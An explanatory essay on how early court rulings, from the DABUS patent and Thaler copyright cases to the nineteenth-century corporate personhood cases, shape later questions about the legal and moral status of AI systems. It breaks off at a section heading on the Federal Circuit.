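# How early rulings on small questions set precedents for the legal and moral status of AI systems

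## How a ruling on a small question can govern larger ones

An AI system's legal status consists of any rights and duties the law lets it hold in its own name. Few legislatures have addressed it, and courts have mostly encountered it while deciding other questions. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for a patent on a drinks container and named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. He also asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture, naming another of his machines as its author. In Canada, an airline passenger asked a tribunal for a refund that the airline's chatbot had wrongly said was available.

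These disputes involved little money, but settling them meant deciding whether a machine can be an "inventor" or an "author", and who is responsible for what a chatbot tells a customer. People who want AI systems to have rights one day and people who want to prevent that both read the rulings closely, because later judges will start from them. How much the rulings affect later cases depends on the rules of precedent.

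### What binds, what persuades, and what decides nothing

In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, a judgment settles a dispute and also serves as authority for later ones. Only the holding is binding. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) explains that in most courts, a statement counts as a holding only if the court needed it to reach the outcome. Any other remark is dictum, which binds no one, though other judges may adopt it. Several US state courts and one federal court of appeals instead treat any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as a holding, even if the outcome didn't depend on it. Suppose a judge rejects a patent because the statute requires a human inventor, then also rules that a machine cannot own property, a point the parties had argued but that no longer mattered to the outcome. Most courts would treat the statement about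 property as dictum, but the minority would treat it as a binding holding.

A holding binds the lower courts of the same system. Elsewhere it has only persuasive authority, so an American judge may ignore an English ruling on AI inventors or follow it because it is well reasoned.

The US Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases cause a good deal of confusion about precedent. The losing party in a lower court petitions for a writ of certiorari, and if fewer than four of the nine justices want the case, the Court turns it away, usually without giving reasons. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in 1950 that a refusal is not a judgment on who was right. The petition may have come too late, the record may be unclear, or the justices may want other courts to work on the problem first. The Court also had too many petitions to explain each refusal. In each of the three preceding terms, it had decided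 between 217 and 260 cases on their merits and refused more than 1,100. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in 1978 that such refusals have "no precedential significance at all".

Lawyers still read too much into the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases. Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal about the picture. A law firm's commentary, Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, told readers that the refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide". That is wrong as a statement of law, because the ruling of the appeals court in Washington, D.C. binds the federal trial court there, but an appeals court in California remains free to disagree. Another firm's note, Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create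 Copyrighted* (2026), correctly says that the Supreme Court can still take up human authorship in a later case. Knobbe Martens' remark is partly accurate as a description of practice, since the Copyright Office registers works for the whole country and applies one rule to all of them, but the Office was already doing that before Thaler filed his petition.

### Why rulings on statutes last

How a ruling can be undone depends on what kind of law it interprets. Judges built the common law of contract and negligence case by case, and they can revise it, or a legislature can replace it with a statute. A constitutional ruling stands until the court overrules it or the country amends its constitution. A legislature can reverse a statutory precedent, a ruling on what the words of a statute mean, at any time by changing the words. Because legislatures can do this, US courts are especially reluctant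 to overrule statutory precedents themselves.

The leading modern statement is the US Supreme Court's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), a dispute over a toy. Stephen Kimble held a patent on a glove that shot foam string so children could play at being Spider-Man. Marvel settled a lawsuit with him by paying about half a million dollars plus 3% of future sales, with no end date. Marvel then came across *Brulotte v. Thys Co.*, a 1964 case about a hop-picking machine, in which the Supreme Court had held that a patent holder cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expires. Kimble asked the Court to overrule *Brulotte*. The Court refused, six to three, even though it found no error in his economic argument and accepted that most scholars agreed with him.

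The majority reasoned that an error in a precedent is never enough to overturn it; the Court also requires a "special justification". That justification must be stronger when the precedent interprets a statute, because critics can ask Congress to change the law. Justice Elena Kagan described such rulings as "balls tossed into Congress's court". Congress had amended the patent laws repeatedly over fifty years without changing the *Brulotte* rule, and had rejected bills that would have replaced it. The majority added that the rule concerned property and contracts, where people are most likely to have relied on it in making plans, and that the surrounding law had not changed. The rule was also easy to apply, because a judge only had to check whether a licence charged for use after the patent expired.

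Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought *Brulotte* deserved none of this protection because the 1964 Court had made policy without really interpreting any words in the Patent Act. The majority answered that the extra protection covers every decision interpreting a statute, whatever the earlier court's reasoning. It allowed one exception, for the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. That act forbids "restraint of trade" in terms so open that Congress must have meant judges to develop them, so the Court revises its antitrust rulings more freely.

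Lower courts have no such choice. The appeals court that heard Kimble's case called the *Brulotte* rule "counterintuitive" and applied it anyway.

If the Supreme Court held that "inventor" means a human being, the ruling would have most of the features that protected *Brulotte* from being overruled. It would set a bright-line rule (a single plain test), interpret a statute, and concern property. If an advocate challenged it ten years later, citing far more capable machines, the Court would probably reply that arguments about innovation belong in Congress. But the Court has not issued such a ruling. It declined to hear Thaler's patent case in 2023 and his copyright case in 2026, so the American rules rest on appeals-court decisions, which the justices could reject without any special justification.

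### Legal personhood and moral status

Public argument often confuses legal personhood with moral status. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) treats the two as logically independent: in most countries animals may have moral status without legal agency, companies have legal agency without moral status, and human beings have both. So a ruling that a machine cannot be an inventor is not evidence about whether it can suffer, and a right to sign contracts would not show that it can.

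Legal personhood can also be divided. Lawyers have traditionally classed everything as either a person or a thing, a scheme that the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), calls orthodox and considers inadequate. Roman slaves could own property with their master's permission. In the United States before the Civil War, courts tried slaves for crimes and heard their appeals, while the law treated them as property for most other purposes. An English husband controlled his wife's land during the marriage but needed her consent to dispose of it. Kurki instead treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate positions. Some are passive, such as the protections that an infant has and other people administer, and others are active, such as the power to make contracts. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023), a chapter by Kurki, applies this to machines. An AI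 system that bought and sold things would need ownership, the legal competence to make transactions, and certain special rights. Making it liable for harm would require giving it duties and property from which to pay.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and propose assembling a different bundle for each purpose. They point to maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. They also cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues also suspect that moral personhood is only a status a community confers. That claim is much more contested, and the case for unbundling legal rights doesn't depend on it.

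The effect of ruling that an AI system is "not a legal person" depends on how the court understands personhood. If personhood is a single general capacity to hold rights, the ruling denies the system every right at once. If it is a bundle of separate rights, the court has to say which right it means. Judges may not have settled on either view. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes the philosopher John Dewey's century-old remark that courts decide such questions "sometimes without any conception or theory at all". The wording of a narrow ruling therefore matters. "An inventor must be a human being" rules out one right, but "a machine has no legal personality" would put the rest in doubt if other courts adopted it.

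### How a narrow ruling spreads

A ruling on a small question can affect larger ones in at least five ways. The simplest is by setting a binding rule. *Brulotte* was about hop-picking machines, but its holding covered patent royalties in general, so it governed a case about foam string half a century later.

Courts also borrow one another's reasoning when they don't have to. A judge interpreting "author" in a copyright statute may find a patent court's discussion of "inventor" useful, and a judge abroad may find both useful. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), observes that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, so a stated reason that later courts take seriously works much like a rule. Advocates treat stated reasons this way. Schauer checked the 222 briefs filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004, and every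 one quoted an earlier decision of the Court.

Patent and copyright offices apply rules to more cases than judges do, because most applicants never go to court. When an official rejects an application under a settled practice, no judgment or appeal follows. Forrest (2024) describes one such case in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*. The US Copyright Office granted Kris Kashtanova a registration for an illustrated book, then revoked it after deciding that Midjourney, an image generator, had produced the pictures. Forrest, a former federal judge, stresses that this dispute and Thaler's depended on the meaning of a statute and did not address the legal status of AI.

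Legislatures can also respond to a court's rule by writing it into a statute, reversing it, or going beyond it with an exclusion statute, which declares that AI systems are not legal persons or that no one may recognise them as such. Even doing nothing has an effect in the United States, where the Supreme Court in *Kimble* counted the fact that Congress had long left a rule unchanged as a reason to keep it.

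Finally, a ruling can change what people believe their neighbours think. The best evidence comes from a far more famous case, the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) report an experiment they ran before the ruling, with 1,673 participants according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Some participants read an invented expert forecast that the Court would probably rule for same-sex marriage, and others read that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and their own attitudes were also warmer. Tankard and Paluck also surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real decision. Respondents' estimates of public support jumped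 after the ruling and were still higher weeks later, but their own attitudes did not change.

The two results differ on personal attitudes, and the survey is the better guide because it tracked responses to an actual ruling. Tankard attributes the stability of personal opinions to religion and other commitments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Attitudes may still change over longer periods. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias declined after states legalised same-sex marriage, and more sharply where states had passed the legislation locally.

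A patent case is unlikely to have an effect this strong. Nearly everyone in the country heard about the marriage ruling, but very few people hear about a patent case over a drinks container. If the effect carries over at all, it is probably through headlines such as "court rules AI is not a person", which readers could take as a sign of where society stands even when the court made no such ruling.

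### What contains a ruling, and why the first one still matters

Courts and legislatures can limit this spread in several ways. A later court can distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a difference in the facts or the statute that makes the old holding inapplicable. Any judge can do this, so it is the routine check. Overruling is rarer, and only the court that set the precedent or a higher one can do it. The legislature can amend the statute. Judges can also limit a ruling as they write it. In *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the 2000 presidential election dispute, the Supreme Court confined its reasoning to the circumstances before it.

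These checks may not fully undo the advantage of coming first. Oona Hathaway's 2001 article *Path Dependence in the Law* gives one reason. Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to shape later ones, so that a poor arrangement can survive because everyone has already built on it. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, summarises Hathaway as claiming that the order in which questions reach the courts can entrench policies nobody had fully considered, which are then very hard to change. Sourgens accepts this description but defends the result, arguing that slow development based on precedent is sustainable and has brought excluded groups in over time. John Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* adds that law does sometimes break out of its path, and that how freely it can do so depends on how many other parts of the law rely on the existing approach.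 Little else relies on the early AI rulings yet, so by Bell's test they will be easiest to change in the next several years.

Schauer worries that the facts of the first case distort the rule made from it. A judge who makes a rule while deciding a dispute has to imagine the future disputes it will cover, and the current one draws attention away from them. Schauer draws on psychological research on availability (people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind), anchoring (first impressions pull later estimates towards them) and framing. His main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official's libel suit against a newspaper threatened the civil rights movement. The Court responded with a rule that makes it extremely hard for public officials to win libel cases, and no other country adopted it in the following forty years. Schauer argues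 that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule in the abstract, though he does not say that theirs was wrong. In her reply, *Judges as Rulemakers*, Emily Sherwin finds the argument about bias very persuasive but the verdict on the common law perhaps too severe.

The early AI cases seem prone to this kind of distortion. Some were test cases, lawsuits that a party brings mainly to obtain a ruling on a general question, and the claimant shaped the facts for that purpose. Thaler insisted that the machine alone was the author of the picture, and Knobbe Martens notes that he gave up the argument that he was its author himself. Most people who use AI to make something do not weaken their own claim this way. A rule written for a work with no human author may fit badly when a person and a machine have worked together for a month.

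### From an inventor to a bank account

Suppose an American appeals court holds that "inventor" in the Patent Act means a human being. Later, an AI system that earns money by selling software applies for a bank account in its own name. The bank refuses, the system's operator sues, and the case goes to a trial court that must follow the appeals court's holdings.

Almost nothing in the ruling binds the trial judge, because the holding covers one word in one statute, and the Patent Act does not regulate bank accounts. The holding would bind only if the new case also depended on who counts as an inventor, for instance if the money in dispute were a payment owed to an inventor. US law does not allow a company to be an inventor either, but companies have bank accounts.

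The appeals court's reasons may be persuasive in later cases, to an extent that depends on what they were. If the court relied on the word "individual", which usually means a human being, its argument also applies to any banking rule that uses that word, but not to a rule that uses "person", which ordinarily includes companies. If it remarked in passing that machines cannot own property, the remark is dictum in most courts, though the bank's lawyers will still quote it. In a court that uses the broader definition Tyler describes, the same remark could be binding, provided that the parties had disputed the point and the appeals court had expressly resolved it.

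Whether the machine in the patent case invented anything is irrelevant, and so is a refusal of certiorari. The system's moral status is also irrelevant, since the law lets a company hold an account whether or not the company can be harmed.

The judge would still probably rule for the bank. An account is a contract and a claim to money, and no American legislature or court has given an AI system the legal capacity to make contracts or own property. A legislature could grant both. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a form of legal personhood, modelled on that of companies, under which an AI system could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Lawmakers would choose which other rights and duties to attach. They could enact this without changing the Patent Act, so an AI system could hold a bank account and still not qualify as an inventor.

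## Corporations: from tax disputes to constitutional rights

American legislatures gave the companies they chartered the power to own property, make contracts and sue. Constitutional rights, which protect companies against legislatures, came from judges, and several of the early cases were tax disputes. This is the longest completed example of small cases adding up to a legal status, and writers on AI often discuss it. Forrest cites it as evidence that American law has never had a single definition of a person.

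### Two boxes of silver

The Bank of the United States was a private, profit-making company chartered by Congress. Georgia's politicians wanted it out of their state, and in 1805 they taxed it. The Bank refused to pay, and in April 1807 a man acting for the tax collector Peter Deveaux carried two boxes, each holding $1,000 in silver, out of its Savannah branch. The Bank sued for $3,000.

The Bank of the United States sued in federal court because it expected Georgia's judges to side with Georgia. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes "between Citizens of different States", so the court had to decide whether a company could use a rule written for citizens. Justice William Johnson, who heard the case in Georgia, ruled that it could not. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*, he reasoned that the corporation's legal identity had replaced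 that of the people who ran it, so it did not matter which state they came from.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in 1809 in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but he looked to the citizenship of its members. If they were citizens of Pennsylvania and Deveaux was a citizen of Georgia, the real dispute was between citizens of different states. Marshall added that the Court had often heard corporations' cases without anyone raising the question. He wrote that those decisions were therefore not authority, but he still gave them "much weight".

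The legal historian Adam Winkler (2018), in *We the Corporations*, treats this as the first corporate rights case in the Supreme Court. He considers it a deliberate test case because the Bank admitted that it had refused to pay the tax partly to get a ruling from the justices. Deveaux's lawyer argued that the Bank was a legal person, separate from its stockholders, and so could not rely on their citizenship. The Bank's lawyer, Horace Binney, asked the Court to ignore that separation. The side that wanted fewer rights for corporations therefore defended corporate personhood, and Winkler finds the same pattern in many later cases. Blair and Pollman (2015), in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, likewise conclude that the Court has long derived corporations' rights from the people associated in them.

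Marshall's rule worked badly. The Court had held in 1806 that every plaintiff must come from a different state than every defendant, and Marshall never explained who counted as a "member". If stockholders counted, a single one living in Georgia would have kept the Bank out of federal court. Congress avoided the problem for the second Bank of the United States by naming the federal courts in its charter, and the Court accepted this in an 1824 opinion that appears in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1*. Other companies had to wait until 1844, when the Court, in *Louisville Railroad v. Letson*, began treating a corporation as a citizen of the state that chartered it. The justices added that Marshall himself had come to regret *Deveaux*. Corporations kept their access to federal court after that, but the official reason for it kept changing. A decade later the Court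 presumed that all of a company's stockholders lived in the chartering state, which was plainly untrue of many companies. In 1958 Congress wrote the modern rule, which makes a corporation a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main place of business.

### A railroad looks for a test case

The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 to protect freed slaves, forbids states to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. California's constitution of 1879 let most property owners subtract their mortgages from the taxable value of their property, but railroads had to pay tax on the full value. The Southern Pacific Railroad, which owed almost $31 million on its mortgage, argued that it was a person under the amendment and that California was discriminating against it.

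The company refused to pay and sought a court ruling. In *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* (2018), Winkler counts more than 60 lawsuits in this campaign, and the railroad's own lawyers called them "test cases". *San Mateo County v. Southern Pacific* was the first to reach the Supreme Court. According to Malcolm Harkins's 2014 article on the history of the corporate person, the two sides drafted their pleadings so that only the constitutional questions would be left to decide, and they arranged for the county to use money equal to the unpaid tax during the lawsuit.

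Justice Stephen Field was closer to the Southern Pacific railroad than a judge should have been. He had advised the railroads to hire the law professor John Norton Pomeroy as one of their lawyers, and he gave Pomeroy memoranda from two judges that only Pomeroy was meant to see. After the Supreme Court argument, he went to a dinner that Leland Stanford, one of the railroad's owners, gave for its legal team. Field had also ruled for the Southern Pacific in a lower federal court before hearing the appeal, but this was common at the time because Supreme Court justices also sat in those courts.

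At that argument, in December 1882, the railroad's lead speaker was Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. Conkling produced the committee's unpublished journal and told the justices that the drafters had changed "citizens" to "persons" to cover corporations. This was false, because the equal protection and due process clauses had used "person" from the start. The drafters had an obvious reason to choose that word, since the Court had said in *Dred Scott* (1857) that Black Americans could never be citizens, though it acknowledged that they were persons.

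Winkler and Harkins disagree about how much the lie mattered. Winkler attributes much of the corporate rights movement's success to it, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*. Harkins finds no evidence that it influenced any court. The county's lawyers did not bother to answer it, and Conkling took no part in the next case, where the railroad's lawyers never mentioned the journal. Harkins is more convincing on this point, but Winkler's larger account of a planned campaign does not depend on Conkling.

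*San Mateo* ended without a ruling. The record was poor. Field's lower-court opinion had put the railroad's mortgages at about $3,000 a mile, when they were above $43,000. The case sat undecided for three years. Then someone paid the tax, and the county asked the Court to drop the appeal, over the objections of its own Supreme Court lawyers, who said the whole purpose of the case had been to get an answer. The Court dismissed it in December 1885, noting that another of the railroad's cases, due for argument the next month, raised the same questions. A litigant with only one lawsuit would have lost its chance at a ruling, but the Southern Pacific had dozens more and had used the delay to assemble a fuller record.

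### What the Court decided about the fences

The next case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886). The county wanted $13,366.53 in tax for 1882, plus penalties and interest. The lawyers argued for four days, almost entirely about the Constitution. Justice John Marshall Harlan instead decided the case for the railroad on how its fences had been assessed for tax.

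In California, a state board valued the franchise, roadway, roadbed, rails and rolling stock of any railroad that ran through more than one county, and local assessors valued the railroad's other property. The board had included the fences along the line, at $300 a mile. Harlan held that it had no power to do so, because California law classed fences as "improvements" to land, which local assessors were supposed to value. He also held that the Court could not subtract the fences and uphold the rest of the tax, because nobody had shown how many miles of fence the board had counted, whether it had counted one side of the track or both, or even whether the railroad owned the fences. A tax that mixes lawful and unlawful parts is void if no one can separate them, so the county could not collect any of the tax.

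Harlan therefore declined to answer the constitutional question. He wrote that courts should not decide such questions unless the case requires it.

Harkins regards the fences as an excuse. The county had pointed out in its brief that a court could deduct $300 a mile for them, and the discrimination over mortgages would have existed with or without the fences. He may be right about the motive. But a court could not calculate the deduction without knowing the number of miles, and the county had not offered at trial to accept a smaller sum.

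The holding of *Santa Clara* concerns who may value fences for tax in California. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it that way in 1888, when it relied on the case to strike down the state board's valuation of a railroad's ferry steamers.

### How a remark became a rule

The case is famous for a remark Chief Justice Morrison Waite made before the lawyers began. According to the official report, he said the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he added. He gave no reasons, and Harlan's opinion does not mention the remark, which was at most dictum.

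The Court's reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, prepared its decisions for publication and wrote a summary, called a headnote, above each one. About two weeks after the decision, he wrote to Waite to check that his memorandum of the remark was correct. Waite replied that it was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to print anything, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decisions". Davis printed the remark. He also opened the headnote by stating that the railroads "are persons within the intent of the clause", as if the Court had held so. A headnote has no legal force, and the Court explained in 1906 that it is the reporter's work and does not state the Court's decision.

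Careful judges noticed that the justices had not decided the constitutional question. Harkins cites a federal court in Georgia that said so in 1887 and a Missouri court that was still unsure in 1901. The Supreme Court was less careful in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), where Field wrote for the Court that corporations are persons under the amendment and that it had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. Later opinions cited the point as settled.

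Waite, a close friend of Davis, confirmed that the memorandum was substantially right, and Harlan quoted the same remark later in 1886, in a dissent in another case. Both facts count against the popular story, repeated in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Corporate Accountability*, that Davis, a former railroad man, inserted the remark on his own initiative. The story is right about his railroad past, as he had been president of a small New York railway. Pamela Karlan, in *Me, Inc*, thinks the justices were so certain of the point that they affirmed it casually.

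The justices may have been less united than Waite suggested. Harkins notes that a New York tax case argued five months after *Santa Clara* raised the same issue, and that the Court at first split evenly on the case. The justices gave no reasons, though, and could have been divided over something else. Even so, the Court would probably have adopted the rule by 1889 without Davis's help, because Field already had a full argument for it.

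He had set it out in his lower-court opinions in the two railroad cases. He reasoned that a corporation is a group of people who have joined together for business, that they keep the protection of their property when they do so, and that a tax on the company's property falls on them. If California could deny railroads a mortgage deduction, he argued, it could also deny one to Black men, sailors or bachelors. Harkins describes these as the only appellate opinions that explain why a corporation can claim a natural person's rights. Because of the remark and the headnote, the Supreme Court did not have to defend the idea against lawyers who would have gone through the amendment's text and history.

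A broad reading of "person" also helped people with no connection to railroads. On the day it decided *Santa Clara*, the Court ruled in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* for Chinese laundry owners whom San Francisco had refused permits. Atkinson (2022) calls the two "twin cases" and finds that the corporate lawyers' expansive view of equal protection won in both.

### The count of cases, and two protests

Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of corporations and 28 about the rights of Black Americans. These often-quoted numbers come from Charles Wallace Collins, a scholar who tried in 1912 to list every Fourteenth Amendment case. He found 604, so corporations account for about 52% and Black Americans for just under 5%. The figures include cases that corporations lost, and they do not show that *Santa Clara* caused the imbalance, since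 companies also had far more money to spend on appeals.

Justice Hugo Black used a more extreme version in 1938. In *Connecticut General Life Insurance v. Johnson*, the Court struck down a California tax on an out-of-state insurer, and Black, in his first year as a justice, dissented alone. He did not believe that "person" in the amendment included corporations. He wrote that in the amendment's first fifty years, more than half of the cases sought protection for corporations and less than half of one per cent sought it for Black Americans. His first figure agrees with Collins's, but the second is about ten times too low.

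Justice William Douglas challenged corporate personhood again in 1949, in *Wheeling Steel v. Glander*, another tax case, and Black joined him. Douglas complained that the Court in *Santa Clara* had given no history, logic or reason to support its view. He argued that if the people wanted to treat corporations like human beings, they could amend the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson, who had written the majority opinion, added an unusual separate note in reply. He pointed out that Ohio had not questioned that the company was a person, and that the Court had consistently held since 1886 that corporations were persons.

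Jackson conceded nothing in his reply about how the rule began, and he did not have to. By 1949 the Court had been deciding tax and regulation cases for sixty years on the assumption that the rule was right. The Court protects constitutional precedents less than statutory ones, and two justices had pointed out this one's embarrassing origin, yet no majority has ever disturbed it.

### What being a "person" did and did not bring

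For a long time the rule gave corporations little beyond protection for their property. The historians Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux argue in an article for the American Historical Association that, from *Santa Clara* onwards, the Court protected corporate property but, except in special circumstances, denied corporations the liberties of human beings. Winkler's examples are consistent with this. In a case from Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts, the Court ruled that a company has no right against self-incrimination, reasoning that the company and its officers are separate persons. In 1907 it denied corporations a constitutional right to turn away unwanted customers. When brewing companies challenged limits on corporate political spending in the 1910s, courts held that the right to influence elections belonged to natural persons.

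This changed after Louisiana's political boss, Huey Long, taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers, most of which opposed him. He said the tax should be called "a tax on lying, two cents per lie". The Court struck it down in 1936, accepting that a newspaper company could claim freedom of the press. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court extended free speech protection to a bank that wanted to spend money opposing a state income tax proposal.

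In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court went further and held, five to four, that corporations may spend their own money to influence elections. The New Republic's *The 200-Year Legal Struggle That Led to Citizens United* describes Winkler's view that this was the logical result of two centuries of rulings. The decision does depend on the early rulings, but indirectly. The majority opinion does not cite *Deveaux*, and because the law at issue was federal, the justices could apply the First Amendment, whose speech clause does not use the word "person". But they relied heavily on *Bellotti*, which involved a state law and therefore the Fourteenth Amendment, which does use the word. In *Bellotti*, the Court cited *Santa Clara* in a footnote to establish that corporations count as persons under that amendment. Marshall's reasoning also reappears in the *Citizens United* majority's description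 of corporations as "associations of citizens".

The early rulings made *Citizens United* easier to write, but they did not require it. Judges who knew *Santa Clara* had rejected the brewers' claim a century earlier. In 2014 the Court let Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, claim a religious exemption from a rule on birth control coverage. Bloch and Lamoreaux, quoted in the Legal History Blog's *Bloch and Lamoreaux Weigh In on Hobby Lobby* (2014), see that decision as a break with the older cases. Their account of the period before 1930 seems more accurate than one that runs in a straight line from 1809 to 2010.

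The Court can also call a corporation a person and still refuse it something that persons have. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), competitors of the telephone company AT&T asked a federal agency for documents from its investigation into whether the company had overcharged a programme for schools. The Freedom of Information Act defines "person" to include corporations, and it exempts law-enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that "personal" is the adjective for "person". An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that adjectives often differ in meaning from their nouns, as "corny" does from "corn", and that people use "personal" for human beings. He left open what privacy a corporation might have under the Constitution. The ruling covers only two words in one statute, but it shows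 that the label "person" can settle little when a judge considers the surrounding text.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The history shows that judges can create a legal status over many years without a legislature or the public choosing it. Winkler says corporations won their rights without a popular movement behind them. An assumption nobody has argued over can also become law. If an appeals court remarked today that an AI system obviously is, or obviously is not, a person, later judges might cite the remark as a holding, as Field did in 1889 with a remark about corporations.

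Most of the rest of this history applies poorly to AI systems. Binney, Marshall and Field all won rights for corporations by pointing to their human members. An AI system has an owner, a developer and users, but it has no members. A judge who looked through it, as Marshall looked through the Bank, would find and protect the company that runs it. To gain rights of its own, an AI system would need a court to treat it as a separate entity that deserves them, but when courts treated corporations as separate from their members, they usually gave them fewer rights.

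Corporations also started with considerable legal rights. The Bank's charter already let it own silver and sue the man who took it, so the justices only had to decide which court it could use. No legislature has given an AI system rights this extensive, though an AI system that controlled a company might be able to use the company's rights.

The Southern Pacific could pay for more than 60 lawsuits, hire two former senators and let a weak case go while it prepared a better one, all in its own interest. An AI system has no money and cannot hire a lawyer, so a person or company has to choose its cases and pay for them, and their interests may differ from the system's. Even Thaler wanted the DABUS patents for himself. The companies with the most to spend on AI litigation also own the systems, and they could lose control over their products if those systems gained rights.

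## The DABUS patent campaign and its defeats in the United States and Britain

Thaler's patent applications were planned test cases. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, leads the Artificial Inventor Project, whose lawyers work for no fee to obtain patents on inventions that no human made. Thaler supplied the machine and the inventions and was the applicant. The project's published summary of the campaign is useful, but it is one party's account, and the judgments show that it is wrong in several places.

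### How the lawyers built the case

Both inventions are modest. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges, which helps containers lock together and makes them easier to grip. The other is an emergency light that pulses about four times a second in a pattern meant to stand out from other lights.

Thaler filed first in Britain, in October and November 2018. The project says it started there because the UK patent office can make a preliminary check of whether an invention is new, non-obvious and useful before dealing with formalities such as who the inventor is. This order mattered because a finding that the container was not new could have ended the case before anyone considered whether a machine could be an inventor. Both applications passed, according to the project, and in July 2019 Thaler filed forms naming DABUS as the inventor. The project adds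 that an office would ordinarily grant a patent after such a check. No court confirmed this. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court accepted that the inventions were new and non-obvious only for the purposes of the appeal.

In September 2019 Thaler combined the two inventions in one international application, which lets an applicant file once and then seek national patents in many countries. The cases that reached the highest courts in Britain and the United States began with separate national applications that he had filed earlier, so the project is not quite right when it describes its filings in 18 jurisdictions as coming from the international application.

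The most important choice was to claim that no human was the inventor. Thaler stated that DABUS had received only general training, that nobody had built it to solve a particular problem, and that the machine itself had recognised the ideas as new and important. This claim kept the legal question simple. If a researcher and an AI system had both contributed, a court could have decided the case by working out who did what, without ruling on machines. The US patent office did not challenge Thaler's account, and the British office had no power to question it. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the British judgment, stressed that whether DABUS created the inventions had "never been investigated".

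Thaler's claim that DABUS, not he, was the inventor made defeat more likely, because it left him with no alternative if the courts held that an inventor must be human. During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked the patent office's barrister, Stuart Baran, what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor, and Baran answered that the office would not have objected. Lord Kitchin wrote in the judgment that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules* quotes Lord Justice Birss as saying in the Court of Appeal that the problem would not have arisen if the applicant "was not such an obsessive".

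The project says it names the machine as inventor because false statements about inventorship can bring criminal penalties in countries such as the United States and Canada, and because taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to human inventors. Both reasons are reasonable, but the campaign also needed a patent office to refuse the application, since an applicant who receives a patent has nothing to appeal in court.

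### The owner of the tree and its fruit

The project wanted patent offices to name DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner, and it claimed no rights for the machine. It therefore needed a legal rule that would give Thaler the machine's inventions. An employer usually owns what its employees invent at work, but DABUS was not an employee and could not sign a contract.

The lawyers turned to accession, the property law doctrine that the owner of a thing owns what it produces. The owner of a tree owns its fruit, and the owner of a cow owns its calf. The project argues that the same doctrine explains who owns a painting made by a 3D printer or bitcoin mined by a computer. Thaler owned DABUS, so on this theory he owned its inventions.

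In the United States, Thaler also filed a document that purported to transfer all of DABUS's rights as an inventor to him. This is hard to reconcile with the project's position that DABUS has no rights, and the project's summary omits it. The British official who first heard the case rejected any such transfer because DABUS had no rights and would have had no power to transfer them even if it did.

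A win on accession would therefore have treated DABUS as property, like the tree, and done little for AI systems themselves. British law gives inventors one personal right, to be named on the patent, but Lord Justice Birss said that a machine has no such right even if it created the invention (quoted in IPwars, 2021).

### How the Federal Circuit read "individual"

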